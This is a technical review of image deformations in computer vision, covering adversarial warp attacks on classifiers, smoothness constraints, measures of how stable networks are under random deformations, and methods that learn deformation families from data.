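In a test of whether people could spot the deformations, 93 participants compared original photographs with their deformed versions, shown side by side for two seconds, and chose the more realistic image in each pair. They chose the deformed version in 47.01% of 2,740 judgements; 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. The deformations were therefore very hard to see at a glance, though the test did not allow a longer look.

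### ADef: repeated linear steps

Alaifari and colleagues' algorithm, ADef, has no smoothness penalty. It starts from the margin f, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, which is negative while the classifier is right. The first-order formula predicts how the margin changes under any small field. Many fields would bring the predicted margin to zero, and ADef chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements:

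t = −f(x) D / Σ_s |D(s)|²,

where D is the margin's deformation gradient. Suppose the margin is −2 and only two pixels have a non-zero gradient, 3 and 1, both horizontal. The sum of squares is 10, so the displacements are 0.6 and 0.2 pixels. Together they raise the margin by 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2, exactly the amount needed.

Because the formula is only approximate, ADef warps the image, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the label changes. This took between four and seven rounds on average. In each round, it can compare several wrong classes and target the one that needs the smallest displacement. To make the field smoother, it blurs D twice with a Gaussian filter and rescales the result so that the predicted margin is still zero.

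Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the label without moving any pixel more than three pixels. The success rates were 99.85% and 99.51% on two MNIST networks, and 98.94% and 99.78% on the ImageNet classifiers Inception-v3 and ResNet-101.

The two groups' results differ for networks trained to withstand pixel-level attacks. On three MNIST networks trained against worst-case pixel changes of up to 0.3, stAdv succeeded in 28% to 50% of cases, while two pixel-level attacks never exceeded 9%. That comparison favours stAdv, because the 0.3 limit applied only to the pixel-level attacks. ADef succeeded in only 6.67% and 20.35% of cases on two networks trained the same way. Part of the gap between stAdv and ADef comes from the choice of networks. On one nearly identical architecture, stAdv succeeded in 28.13% of cases and ADef in 20.35%. In that comparison, stAdv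 had the harder task of producing a chosen label, but it had no cap on displacement.

Xia and Li's later results suggest that robustness to pixel changes partly carries over to deformations. When they attacked CIFAR-10 networks with iterative deformations, VGG-11's accuracy was 10.5% after ordinary training, 60.1% after training on adversarial pixel changes and 66.3% after training on adversarial deformations. The two kinds of adversarial training lowered its accuracy on clean images from 90.1% to 80.8% and 82.8%, respectively.

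### One field for every image

Both algorithms compute a new field for each image. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a small network to produce one field that misleads a classifier on as many images as possible. The method can also produce a pattern of pixel noise shared across images. It uses the logarithm of one plus the usual training loss, so that a few images with extremely large losses do not dominate the optimization.

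They replaced the smoothness penalty with a cap of 0.1 on the root-mean-square difference between neighbouring displacements across the image. They interpret the cap as applying to every pair of neighbours, but individual pairs can exceed it.

Their main results combine the field with noise, so they show how much the field adds to noise but not its effect alone. On ImageNet, noise of up to 0.04 per pixel changed the GoogLeNet classifier's answer on 90.60% of images, and adding the shared field raised this to 97.82%. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 5.3 percentage points for one network and about one point for each of two others. When they used slightly weaker noise and tried a combined attack made for one ImageNet classifier on another, it changed between 32% and 94% of answers.

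A single deformation field that changes a model's output on thousands of new photographs is closer to evidence that the output depends on the deformation in a regular way than an attack fitted to one image, because its success can't be due to the peculiarities of one photograph. The shared field can also be applied to a new image without further fitting.

But the shared field is tied to positions in the frame, so it can't follow an ear or a wheel from one picture to the next. The same displacement may fall on an edge in one image and on blank sky in another. Even if it always falls on an edge, its effect can reverse. The displacement darkens the edge in the row of pixels above, but would lighten the edge if the row ran from black to white. A linear score that rose in the first case would fall in the second. A shared field can therefore show that a model is unstable without identifying any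 visible property that the model uses.

Sharing one warp across images also makes it easier to see in some of them. Zhang and colleagues found that bends became noticeable in images with straight lines once the cap exceeded 0.1, while much larger distortions went unnoticed in other images.

### Pixel changes in disguise

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, doubt that attacks like stAdv deform shapes. In their experiments, these attacks tended to permute pixels locally within certain regions, whatever the weight λ on the smoothness penalty. They suggest this happens because rearranging pixels where colours change abruptly is enough to affect the model, and because the objective, unlike the formula for a rotation, does not describe a change of shape.

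The first-order formula shows why the concern is plausible. Suppose an attacker wants to add a faint pattern r to a greyscale image. Wherever the image has contrast, the field

t(s) = r(s) ∇x(s) / |∇x(s)|²

produces approximately that pattern. If the slope is 0.5, a displacement of 0.1 pixels raises a value by 0.05, and the opposite displacement at the next pixel lowers that one by 0.05. A free displacement field can therefore imitate almost any faint pixel pattern except in flat regions. The imitation is rougher in colour, because two displacement values have to produce the changes in three colour channels.

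The total-variation penalty discourages such fields but does not exclude them. Displacing a 3 × 3 patch by half a pixel gives a penalty of 6, because 12 pairs of neighbouring pixels straddle the patch's boundary and each contributes 0.5. Displacing a 30 × 30 patch by the same amount gives 60. If a few sensitive pixels are enough to change the label, the small patch is the solution with the lower penalty.

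Sun and colleagues support their claim about local changes with example images but do not measure how local the changes are. "Permute" is also too strong for small warps. Two neighbouring pixels can sample the image in reverse order only if their displacements differ by more than one pixel, which is impossible when every displacement is below half a pixel. Sun and colleagues describe the effect in their high-resolution examples as mainly a local blur.

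In their robustness measurements, training CIFAR-10 networks against pixel-level attacks raised average accuracy under flow attacks from 9% to 72%, but lowered it under attacks built from rotations, shifts and other whole-image transformations from 57% to 19%. The same pattern appeared on two other datasets. This indirectly suggests that flow attacks exploit much the same weaknesses as pixel-level attacks. However, the flow attack in this experiment limited displacement instead of using a smoothness penalty, so it allowed rougher displacement fields than stAdv does.

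The evidence from stAdv is mixed. Xiao and colleagues show pictures in which neighbouring displacements mostly point the same way, though they note that the directions sometimes differ along an edge. When they averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 block, the CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 45% to 50% of the deformed images. They report that the same averaging restores accuracy to about 70% or 80% for two pixel-level attacks. Many of the deformations therefore relied on detail that a slight blur destroys, though apparently a smaller share than among the pixel-level attacks.

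Some optimized warps change a shape in a way that a person can interpret. In one of Alaifari and colleagues' examples, the top of a 4 curves inwards slightly, making the digit look more like a 9. The criticism is best understood as a warning that a displacement field is not automatically interpretable.

### Constraints that prevent local scrambling

The most direct remedy is to make neighbouring pixels move together. Alaifari and colleagues tested this on Inception-v3 by widening the Gaussian filter that smooths ADef's deformation field.

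| Filter width (standard deviation, pixels) | Success rate | Average largest displacement (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 |

Broad deformations needed more movement and failed more often, which suggests that much of the unsmoothed attack's efficiency came from fine local detail. They still changed the label in two-thirds of cases. The three-pixel limit may understate their success, because a wide, smooth movement of four pixels can look harmless.

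A deformation field defined by coarse control points has the same restriction built in. *AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026) deforms three-dimensional skull scans until a set of classifiers assigns them to the other sex. It places 32 control points along each axis of a 256 × 256 × 128 scan and interpolates smoothly between them. This leaves 98,304 displacement values to optimize instead of about 25 million.

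The gradient for each control point is a weighted sum over the surrounding region, so if one position would affect the classifiers more by moving left and its neighbour by moving right, their contributions largely cancel. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which targets classifiers of radar images, similarly restricts the deformation by using thin-plate splines to extend the movement of a limited set of control points smoothly across the whole image.

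Penalties on derivatives are more flexible. Friedrich and colleagues penalize the field's squared first and second derivatives. Unlike total variation, squaring discourages abrupt changes. A rise of one pixel adds 1 to the first-derivative penalty if it happens in a single step, but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if it takes ten equal steps. The second-derivative penalty applies only where the field bends, so it is zero for uniform stretching or shearing. Optimization can still produce a field with a high penalty if that field changes the model's output enough, so a strict cap on the derivatives gives a firmer guarantee than a weighted penalty.

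An invertible warp does not fold the image, because it keeps sampling positions in order along a row. This requires that the displacement never fall by a full pixel or more from one pixel to the next. A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation with a smooth inverse, so it neither tears nor folds the image. *TPIE* (2024), an image-editing method, illustrates the tearing and crossing that can appear without this constraint.

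A diffeomorphism can be made by moving every point along a smooth velocity field for a fixed time. *Learning to Represent Surroundings, Anticipate Motion and Take Informed Actions* (2024), which uses such flows to generate stable motions, explains that following the field backwards for the same time returns each point to its start. The optimizer can therefore adjust the velocities freely, and the warp will be invertible as long as they remain smooth.

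An invertible deformation can still make noise-like changes to an image. If displacements along a row alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 pixels, the sampling positions are alternately 0.8 and 1.2 pixels apart. They stay in order, so the warp can be inverted, yet it can still imitate a fine pixel pattern. Preventing this requires limiting how quickly the displacement field varies, through coarse control points or tight bounds on its derivatives. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani limit the variation by building every deformation from a fixed set of smooth fields. However, a coarse field also excludes some real changes of shape, such as a small bend in one thin stroke of a digit.

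## Random smooth deformations as a measuring baseline

Random deformations, drawn without reference to the model, show how strongly it usually responds to a deformation, while an optimized warp shows how strongly it can respond. Suppose k numbers describe a deformation and the model's score is nearly linear in them. An optimizer that moves along the gradient then changes the score by √k times the root-mean-square change from random moves of the same size. This ratio is about 2.8 when k is 8, and about 45 when each pixel of a 32 × 32 image has its own horizontal and vertical displacement, which makes k 2,048. A model can therefore be stable under almost every randomly drawn deformation and still fail under one that an optimizer finds.

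A fair test of an optimized warp also needs a comparison with random deformations of the same size. Random deformations don't depend on any model, so researchers can apply the same ones to many networks.

### Pooling and smooth filters

*Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) used random deformations to test an assumption about pooling in convolutional networks. These networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Many also have pooling layers, which replace each small block of activations with its average or maximum. Newer networks did well with almost no pooling, although engineers had long believed that pooling made networks stable to small movements and that recognizing objects required this stability.

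To deform an ImageNet photograph, Ruderman and colleagues placed a 5 × 5 grid of control points on it, moved each point at random by up to 10 pixels horizontally and vertically, and interpolated between the points with thin-plate splines. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 images they used a 3 × 3 grid and a limit of 2 pixels. They measured the effect at each layer by the normalized cosine distance,

d(r(x), r(τx)) / median d(r(x), r(y)),

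where r(x) is the layer's representation of image x, τx is the deformed image, y is another image from the dataset, and d is one minus the cosine similarity. If a deformation moves the representation by 0.06 and two unrelated images are typically 0.3 apart, the result is 0.2. A value of 1 would mean that the deformation had as much effect as swapping in a different picture. The division makes layers comparable even when some spread images further apart than others.

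Before training, networks with pooling were more stable than networks without it, and more stable than the task required. Training made the networks with pooling more sensitive, and both kinds ended up with very similar patterns of sensitivity from layer to layer.

Ruderman and colleagues attribute the final pattern largely to smooth filters, in which neighbouring weights are similar. Two three-weight filters show why smoothness helps. If a single bright pixel moves from the first weight to the second, the output of (1, 1, 1) stays at 1, while the output of (1, −1, 1) changes from 1 to −1. The researchers measure roughness by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring weights and dividing by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which gives 0 for the smooth filter and about 1.33 for the rough one.

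Ruderman and colleagues made untrained networks more stable to deformation by blurring the networks' random filters, which is the clearest evidence that smoother filters increase stability. For trained networks the evidence is correlational. In artificial tasks where each class consisted of deformed copies of one handwritten digit, stronger deformations led to smoother learned filters. Filters also became smoother during training on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. When the training labels were random, however, different architectures kept very different patterns of stability, so the similarity in stability between trained networks depends on the task and not on the images alone.

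### A maximum-entropy family of deformations

Ruderman and colleagues did not examine whether more stable networks are more accurate. Petrini and colleagues did, using deformations that are typical for their size and otherwise as arbitrary as possible. They describe a position in the image by coordinates u and v, each running from 0 to 1, and measure the size of a displacement field τ by

‖∇τ‖² = ∫ (|∇τ_u|² + |∇τ_v|²) du dv,

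where τ_u and τ_v are the horizontal and vertical displacements. This quantity grows as neighbouring points move differently. Among all probability distributions with a given average size, Petrini and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread out and so adds the fewest further assumptions.

They also kept the border of the image fixed, which makes each displacement a sum of sine waves that vanish at the edges:

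τ_u = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv).

Here i and j count the half-waves across and down the image. The vertical displacement has the same form with its own coefficients D_ij. Substituting both sums into the definition of size gives

‖∇τ‖² = (π²/4) Σ (i² + j²)(C_ij² + D_ij²).

When the average of such a sum of squares is fixed, the distribution with the greatest entropy makes the coefficients independent and Gaussian, with every term contributing equally on average. The average of (i² + j²)C_ij² must therefore be the same for all modes. If that average is T, each coefficient has mean 0 and variance

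T/(i² + j²).

The temperature T, named by analogy with physics, sets the overall strength of the deformation. Finer waves have smaller coefficients, but there are so many of them that they would still dominate its size. Petrini and colleagues therefore keep only the waves with i² + j² ≤ c².

Their main comparison of architectures uses c = 3, which leaves four modes in each direction and eight random numbers in all. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a root-mean-square displacement of one pixel requires T to be about 0.0019. The coefficients then have these typical sizes:

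| Mode (i, j) | Variance | Standard deviation in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | T/2 | 0.99 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | T/5 | 0.62 |
| (2, 2) | T/8 | 0.49 |

A much smaller T causes the interpolation problem described earlier, and if T is too large, the image folds and shapes break apart. For c = 3, Petrini and colleagues' approximate formula gives an upper limit of about 0.013, so one-pixel deformations are well below it.

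### Stability relative to noise

A network f that changes little under these deformations might simply change little under everything. Petrini and colleagues therefore divide its response to deformations by its response to noise:

R_f = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩.

The brackets denote an average over test images and random draws. The main results use the median, but the mean leads to the same conclusions. The noise η has a random direction in pixel space, and its L2 size equals the average pixel change that the deformations cause. An R_f of 1 means the network responds equally to deformations and noise. Because the definition squares the distances, an R_f of 0.01 means deformations move the output about a tenth as far as noise does.

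Untrained networks had an R_f of about 1. After training, modern convolutional networks generally reached values between 0.01 and 0.1, and R_f fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones. On CIFAR-10, R_f began to fall only once the training set reached roughly 1,000 images. Training on shifted and flipped copies of the images had only a mild effect on R_f. In a fully connected network, which has no filters that slide across the image, R_f rose during training.

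Petrini and colleagues then compared 15 architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that

test error ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

An R_f of 0.01 gives an error of about 2% (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), and an R_f of 0.04 gives 4%. The correlation between the logarithms of R_f and test error was 0.97.

Absolute stability to deformations predicted error much less well. To measure it, Petrini and colleagues divided the response to deformations by the typical difference in output between two test images. They call this D_f, and the same measure for noise G_f, so R_f = D_f/G_f. The correlation between D_f and test error was only 0.62, because more accurate networks tended to be more sensitive to small changes in general. Networks with the same D_f can therefore have very different predicted errors. If two networks both have a D_f of 0.01, but G_f is 0.025 for one and 0.5 for the other, their R_f values are 0.4 and 0.02, and the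 formula predicts errors of about 13% and 3%.

Petrini and colleagues explain the greater sensitivity with a simple model in which the correct label depends on only one coordinate. Two training points on opposite sides of the boundary may both lie close to it yet be far apart in the irrelevant coordinates. A network that uses every coordinate can change its output gradually over that distance, whereas one that ignores the irrelevant coordinates has to change it abruptly at the boundary. The network that ignores them generalizes better but is more sensitive to noise.

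This account fits the CIFAR-10 results, but noise sensitivity alone already correlated with error there at 0.85 in strength, so much of the predictive power of R_f does not come from deformations. Relative stability also had a smaller advantage on most other datasets:

| Dataset | Correlation of D_f with error | Correlation of R_f with error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | 0.94 |
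| MNIST | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.87 | 0.81 |

On SVHN, absolute stability was the better predictor. The formula is therefore best read as a fit to one dataset and the architectures of its time, which did not include vision transformers. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, Petrini (2023) claims more cautiously that networks more invariant to deformations tend to perform better. The thesis also argues that learning features can harm fully connected networks because they lose this invariance, so a method with fixed features might work better. It comes from the same research group, so it is not an independent test.

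### Warping the background of a robot's view

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used random warps to test explanations of one such model, π0.5, in simulation. Their own method maps the image regions that matter to the model by blurring random parts of the image and measuring how much the predicted action changes. Across 41 tasks, the model succeeded less often when more of these regions lay in background irrelevant to the task (correlation −0.77).

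To check the maps, Zhang and colleagues altered only the background, by changing its texture, hiding patches of it or warping it. For the warp, they drew a random displacement at each pixel, smoothed the field with a Gaussian filter 10 pixels wide, and scaled it to a maximum shift of 25 pixels. A faithful map should change more when the action changes more. On tasks absent from training, the correlation between the change in the map and the change in the action was 0.79 under the warp. It was 0.60 for maps based on the model's attention weights and 0.48 for maps based on the size of its internal image vectors.

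The comparison favors Zhang and colleagues' method, because that method builds its maps from changes in the action. Their warp is also not a smooth deformation of the whole image. Each background pixel takes its new value from a displaced position that may lie on the robot, so a copy of part of the gripper can appear in the background while the real gripper stays in place. If the action changes, the model may be responding to the second gripper rather than to the deformed background.

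### Graded shape changes for models and people

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared how vision-language models and people respond as an object's shape gradually changes. They gave 90 objects invented names, then altered each object in up to 20 cumulative steps. Five models and 30 people saw the original beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. By the tenth step of shape deformation, people's average rating was below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

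In a control experiment, Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of entirely different objects, and it still gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases. Some of the high ratings may therefore reflect a tendency to agree rather than a judgement about shape, so they do not by themselves show that the models are too stable to deformation. The ratings also measure something different from R_f, since a model's internal representation can change a great deal while its stated answer stays the same.

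Tür and colleagues asked Gemini image models to "strongly deform, warp, or mutate" the object, an instruction that also allowed them to melt or fracture it. The resulting deformations were not random draws from a known family either. No displacement field describes them, so nobody can match their size to noise or repeat the same deformation on another object. In a manual check of 100 edits of various kinds, 18 were faulty. The study does include a human judgement of how much deformation is too much, which R_f lacks. R_f rewards a network for ignoring deformations, so it is a sensible measure only when they are too small to change what the object is.

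### Why an average cannot name a deformation

The average response to random deformations cannot identify which deformation a model is sensitive to, because models sensitive to different deformations can have the same average. For example, among Petrini and colleagues' four modes, one network might respond only to the horizontal (1, 1) mode, which pushes the middle of the image sideways, with its output changing by 1 per unit of the coefficient. Another might respond only to the horizontal (2, 2) mode, which pushes neighbouring quarters of the image in opposite directions, with its output changing by 2 per unit. The average squared change is 1² × T/2 = T/2 for the first network and 2² × T/8 = T/2 for the second. If the networks also respond equally to noise, they have the same R_f, and drawing more deformations makes the estimated averages more precise but does not distinguish the networks.

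An analyst could record the coefficients of every draw and distinguish these networks by checking which coefficients predict the change in output. The random draws would then only supply data for a search for sensitive directions. That search would also be limited to the available modes, which are fixed to the image frame, like the shared deformation field discussed earlier.

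## Learning a deformation family from data

The sine waves that Petrini and colleagues use come from a formula, so they are the same for digits, faces and X-rays. Researchers can instead fit a family of deformations to data. Four methods for this differ mainly in the data they require. The simplest needs only a collection of photographs, while the other three need pairs of images that show the same thing, or the same kind of thing, in different forms.

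### A bank of waves reduced to a basis

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani start with a fixed bank of displacement fields and use photographs to decide which combinations to keep. The bank is built from 36 sine waves, with one to six half-waves across the image and one to six down it. The waves vanish at the border, so a deformation never brings in content from outside the frame. Each wave serves once as a horizontal displacement and once as a vertical one, giving 72 fields, B₁ to B₇₂. A deformation is a list of 72 coefficients u, and its displacement field is Σ uₐBₐ.

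Next they measure how each field changes each of 500 training photographs from CIFAR-10. The deformation tangent of field a at image x is the pixel change per unit of uₐ for a very small step. They estimate it by warping the image a short way in both directions:

τₐ(x) = [x(+hBₐ) − x(−hBₐ)] / 2h.

Here x(hBₐ) is the image after a warp by h times the field, where h is set so that the root-mean-square displacement is 0.5 pixels. Warping in both directions cancels the interpolation error described earlier. In the row of six pixels that ran from white to black, a shift of 0.2 pixels changed the third pixel by 0.1, while the opposite shift left it unchanged. Half the difference between the two results is 0.05, which equals the change expected from the slope.

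The last step finds the combinations of fields that change the photographs most. Placing an image's 72 tangents side by side gives a matrix T(x) with 72 columns and one row for each of the image's 3,072 pixel values. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani describe the covariance of the tangents in words. Leaving aside whether one first subtracts the average tangent, the natural formula is

C = average of T(x)ᵀT(x) over the 500 images.

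A vector w of 72 coefficients defines a combination of the 72 fields, and wᵀCw is the average squared pixel change per unit step along that combination. The coefficient vectors that maximize this change are the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues, and the top 64 form the learned basis.

The smaller families consist of the first 8, 16 or 32 of these eigenvectors, so going from 16 to 32 dimensions adds directions without changing the first 16. The photographs have the most influence on the smallest family, which leaves out 64 of the bank's 72 dimensions, and little on the largest, which leaves out only 8.

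### One coordinate, many pixel patterns

Each coordinate of this family specifies a movement, and the resulting pixel change depends on the image's content. For example, the horizontal field with one half-wave in each direction pushes the middle of the image sideways. In a photograph of a ship against a pale sky, this produces thin light and dark lines along the sides of the hull and mast. In a photograph of a frog on gravel, it produces speckle over most of the frame, while in a photograph of clear sky it produces almost no change.

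Suppose the coordinate moves one sampling position 0.2 pixels to the right. If the slope there is 0.5 in one image, −0.5 in a second and 0 in a third, the pixel changes by 0.1, −0.1 and 0, which average to zero. An additive pattern would add the same value, such as 0.1, to that pixel in all three images, so no single additive pattern can reproduce the coordinate's effect.

To first order, a model's response to the coordinate is J(x)τₐ(x), where J(x) is the model's Jacobian at image x. Both factors vary between images, and the response can change sign. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani average squared responses when they look for sensitive directions in the family, because responses of opposite sign could cancel in a plain average.

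Like the shared fields discussed earlier, the coordinate is fixed to the image frame, so it represents the same movement in every image, but not the same change in meaning.

### What the covariance favours

The first-order formula for a warp shows which directions this fitting keeps. For two horizontal fields and a greyscale image, the entry of C is approximately

C_ab = Σ_s Bₐ(s) B_b(s) q(s),

where q(s) is the average squared horizontal slope at position s over all the photographs. If q were the same everywhere, this sum would be zero for any two different sine waves and equal for every wave paired with itself. No horizontal field would then outrank another, and the order of the eigenvectors would be arbitrary. The ranking therefore comes mainly from where photographs tend to have contrast, and in which direction. If q is 0.04 in the middle of the frame and 0.01 near the border, moving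 the middle causes four times as much squared pixel change as the same movement near the border. CIFAR-10 photographs usually have their subject near the middle, so the leading directions probably concentrate their movement there.

The estimate also misses some fine texture. Along a row of pixels that alternates between black and white, each pixel's two neighbours are equal, so the estimated slope is zero. Such texture adds nothing to C, although shifting the image by half a pixel would blur it to uniform grey.

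None of this involves a model, so a reduced basis can omit directions to which a model is sensitive. Suppose direction A has a mean squared pixel change of 9 and direction B has 1, while a model's squared response per unit of squared pixel change is 0.01 along A and 4 along B. The model's squared sensitivity is then 0.09 along A and 4 along B. A one-dimensional basis would keep A and lose 98% of the total squared sensitivity. Only directions with an eigenvalue of zero are safe to drop, because moving along them changes no pixels and therefore cannot affect any model.

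Some evidence suggests that high-variance directions are informative about models. In a separate experiment with additive pixel changes, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tried to match corresponding layers of independently trained networks by comparing their sensitivities. They matched 71.7% of layers correctly with 16 random pixel directions and 77.5% with the 16 directions along which the images vary most. With 768 directions of each kind, they matched 85.1% and 93.8%, respectively. However, the experiment did not use deformations, and matching layers is a different task from finding what a model relies on.

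The probe experiments have no control that uses a basis chosen at random from the bank. Every control uses the same learned basis, so the results cannot show whether fitting the basis to photographs improved on a random choice.

### Deformations that occur between real images

Tangent covariance ranks movements by how visible they would be, but that ranking is not evidence that real frogs or ships differ from one another in those ways. *Dreaming More Data* (Hauberg, Freifeld and colleagues, 2016) estimates the deformations that turn one real image into another of the same class, then models the distribution of those deformations to enlarge training sets with realistic new examples.

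They took 500 MNIST digits from each class and linked each digit to its five nearest neighbours. For every linked pair, they looked for a warp that makes one digit resemble the other. They scored each warp by combining the squared pixel difference after warping with a prior that favours gradual changes in movement. This gave an average of 2,940 warps per class.

Hauberg and colleagues divide the image of a digit into triangles and specify a velocity at each of the 25 corners inside the border. The velocity is zero on the border and varies linearly within each triangle, so 50 numbers describe the whole field. A separate displacement at every pixel would take 1,568 numbers, and their covariance matrix would have over a million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 2,940 examples.

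The warp follows this velocity field for one unit of time, so reversing the velocity undoes it, as with the earlier flows. Adding the velocity to the position in one step would be quicker, but it can fold the image. Suppose the velocity at position x is −2x near 0. Adding it sends x to −x, so points to the left and right of 0 change places. Following the flow sends x to e⁻²x, or about 0.14x, which squeezes the region but keeps its points in order.

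Because the deformations are reversible, if the velocity coefficients θ turn the first digit of a pair into the second, −θ turns the second into the first. Counting each pair both ways makes the average exactly zero, which corresponds to no deformation. The model for each class is a zero-mean Gaussian over the 50 coefficients, with a covariance computed from the aligned pairs. To make a new digit, one draws coefficients from this distribution, follows the flow to get a warp, and applies it to a random training image of the class.

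The leading directions correspond to visible changes in a digit's shape. The first principal component for the digit 2 bends the tail up or down, and the one for the digit 8 moves the point where the stroke crosses itself. Hauberg and colleagues tested the whole learned distribution by training classifiers on ten million generated digits and comparing the distribution with InfiMNIST, a collection that uses hand-designed deformations.

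| Training set | Error, fully connected network | Error, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Original MNIST | 1.42% | 0.65% |
| Hand-designed deformations | 0.89% | 0.49% |
| Learned deformations | 0.58% | 0.44% |
| Hand-designed, from 500 digits per class | 2.59% | 1.04% |
| Learned, from 500 digits per class | 1.06% | 0.84% |

The errors suggest that the learned warps mostly preserve a digit's identity and cover variation that the hand-designed ones miss. The advantage is large for the fully connected network, but for the convolutional network trained on the full set it is only 0.05 percentage points, about as large as the reported uncertainty.

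The method fails when no smooth warp connects two images. Some handwritten 2s have a loop and others do not, and some 8s are open at the top. A diffeomorphism cannot close a gap or add a loop, so the alignment returns a distorted digit with the wrong structure. The model also samples the warp and the image independently, so it may apply a warp learned from 2s with loops to a 2 without one.

Photographs are harder still, because two pictures of dogs may differ in pose, viewpoint and background, and no warp turns one into the other. Hauberg and colleagues name alignment as the main limitation and point to medical scans, where it is routine. *AtlasMorph* (2025), a recent example from brain imaging, learns template brains that vary with the subjects' attributes. It also produces its warps by following a velocity field that stays constant over time.

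### Changes learned from pairs of clean and altered images

Some families of changes have no convenient displacement field at all. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, require only examples of a clean image x together with an altered version x̃. A generator g takes the clean image and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces an altered image. The perturbation set of x is everything that the generator produces from codes of limited size:

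S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

Wong and Kolter state two properties such a set should have. The necessary subset property requires the set to contain an image close to each real altered version, so a worst-case search does not miss real changes. The sufficient likelihood property requires random draws from the set to give real altered versions a high enough probability, which matters when the draws serve as extra training data.

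They learn the set with a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts. An encoder sees both images and proposes a distribution of codes that describe the change. A prior network sees only the clean image and predicts which codes are likely. The generator rebuilds the altered image from the clean one and a code. Training maximizes

E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior's distribution).

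The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes a mismatch between the two distributions of codes. Both are necessary, because a code that reproduces the change perfectly is useless if it lies far outside the region that defines the set. The prior network shifts and scales this region for each clean image, so ε limits how far a code can lie from the network's prediction for that image.

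Wong and Kolter prove that good training implies both properties. Suppose the encoder's codes rebuild the altered image with an expected squared error of at most e, and let r be the radius that contains a share 1 − α of the prior's probability. Some image in the set then has an error of at most e/(1 − α), provided the set's radius is somewhat larger than r, by an amount that shrinks with the mismatch. With α = 0.5, for example, the bound is 2e. The bound on the average error of random draws has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the mismatch, so it can be very loose. Measurements on test images are therefore more informative:

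| Type of change | Error of the best match found in the set | Average error of random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated, scaled and shifted MNIST digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Blur, weather and digital corruptions of CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Changes in the lighting of a scene | 0.006 | 0.049 |

The errors depend on the scale of the pixel values and on the dataset, so they should only be compared within a row. In each row, a search finds a much better match than a random draw, as expected if the set contains distinct changes. One altered copy of each digit was enough to learn the rotations and shifts, with a best-match error of 0.10. Independent pixel noise was much harder to learn, because a short code can describe a rotation but not hundreds of unrelated pixel values. For noise, the best match had an error of 0.25 and random draws 0.32, so searching helped little.

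A set can have a low best-match error and still contain unrealistic images. Wong and Kolter give the example of a function that is zero except for a narrow spike. As the spike gets taller and narrower, the function's average goes to zero while its maximum grows without limit. Likewise, a generator can perform well on average and still produce nonsense from a few codes. Wong and Kolter argue that members of the set should differ from each other to some extent, because a set of rotations has to contain images that differ greatly from any one rotated digit. However, distance from one example does not distinguish an unusual rotation from an artifact.

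This weakness matters more for explanation than for training. An optimizer that searches the set for a change in a model's output may settle on the rare codes where the generator fails, and the result then reflects the generator as well as the model. Wong and Kolter make this more likely by setting the radius ε large enough to include the average code of every validation pair, since a single unusual pair can then enlarge the set for all images.

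The draws also vary in how useful they are as training data. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on draws from the learned set classified 90.5% of corrupted test images correctly, compared with 87.7% for one trained directly on the corruptions. In the lighting experiment, where networks labelled the materials in a scene, training on draws gave 41.5% accuracy, compared with 45.2% for training on the real lighting changes.

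### Continuous transformations of a latent space

Transport operators need pairs too, but neither image has to be an altered copy of the other. Connor, Fallah and Rozell (2021), in *Learning Identity-Preserving Transformations on Data Manifolds*, first train an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a latent vector z and decodes the vector back into an image. A transport operator is a square matrix Ψ that sets a direction of motion at every point of this latent space. Several operators act together through the matrix exponential:

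ẑ = exp(Σ c_m Ψ_m) z,

where the coefficient c_m says how far to move along operator m.

A two-dimensional example shows why the method uses the matrix exponential. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) generates rotation. Applied to the vector (1, 0) with a coefficient of π/2, the exponential gives (0, 1), a quarter-turn that stays on the unit circle. A straight step of the same size gives (1, 1.57), which is nearly twice as far from the centre. If realistic images lie along a curve in latent space, operators can follow that curve over long distances, whereas a straight step along the tangent would leave it.

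For each pair with latent vectors z₀ and z₁, training minimizes

½‖z₁ − exp(Σ c_m Ψ_m) z₀‖² + (γ/2) Σ‖Ψ_m‖² + ζ Σ|c_m|.

The first term penalises errors in mapping one vector to the other with the operators. The second keeps the operators small, and the third penalises using many of them. The algorithm finds the coefficients for each pair, adjusts the operators slightly and repeats. A final stage adjusts the autoencoder and the operators together.

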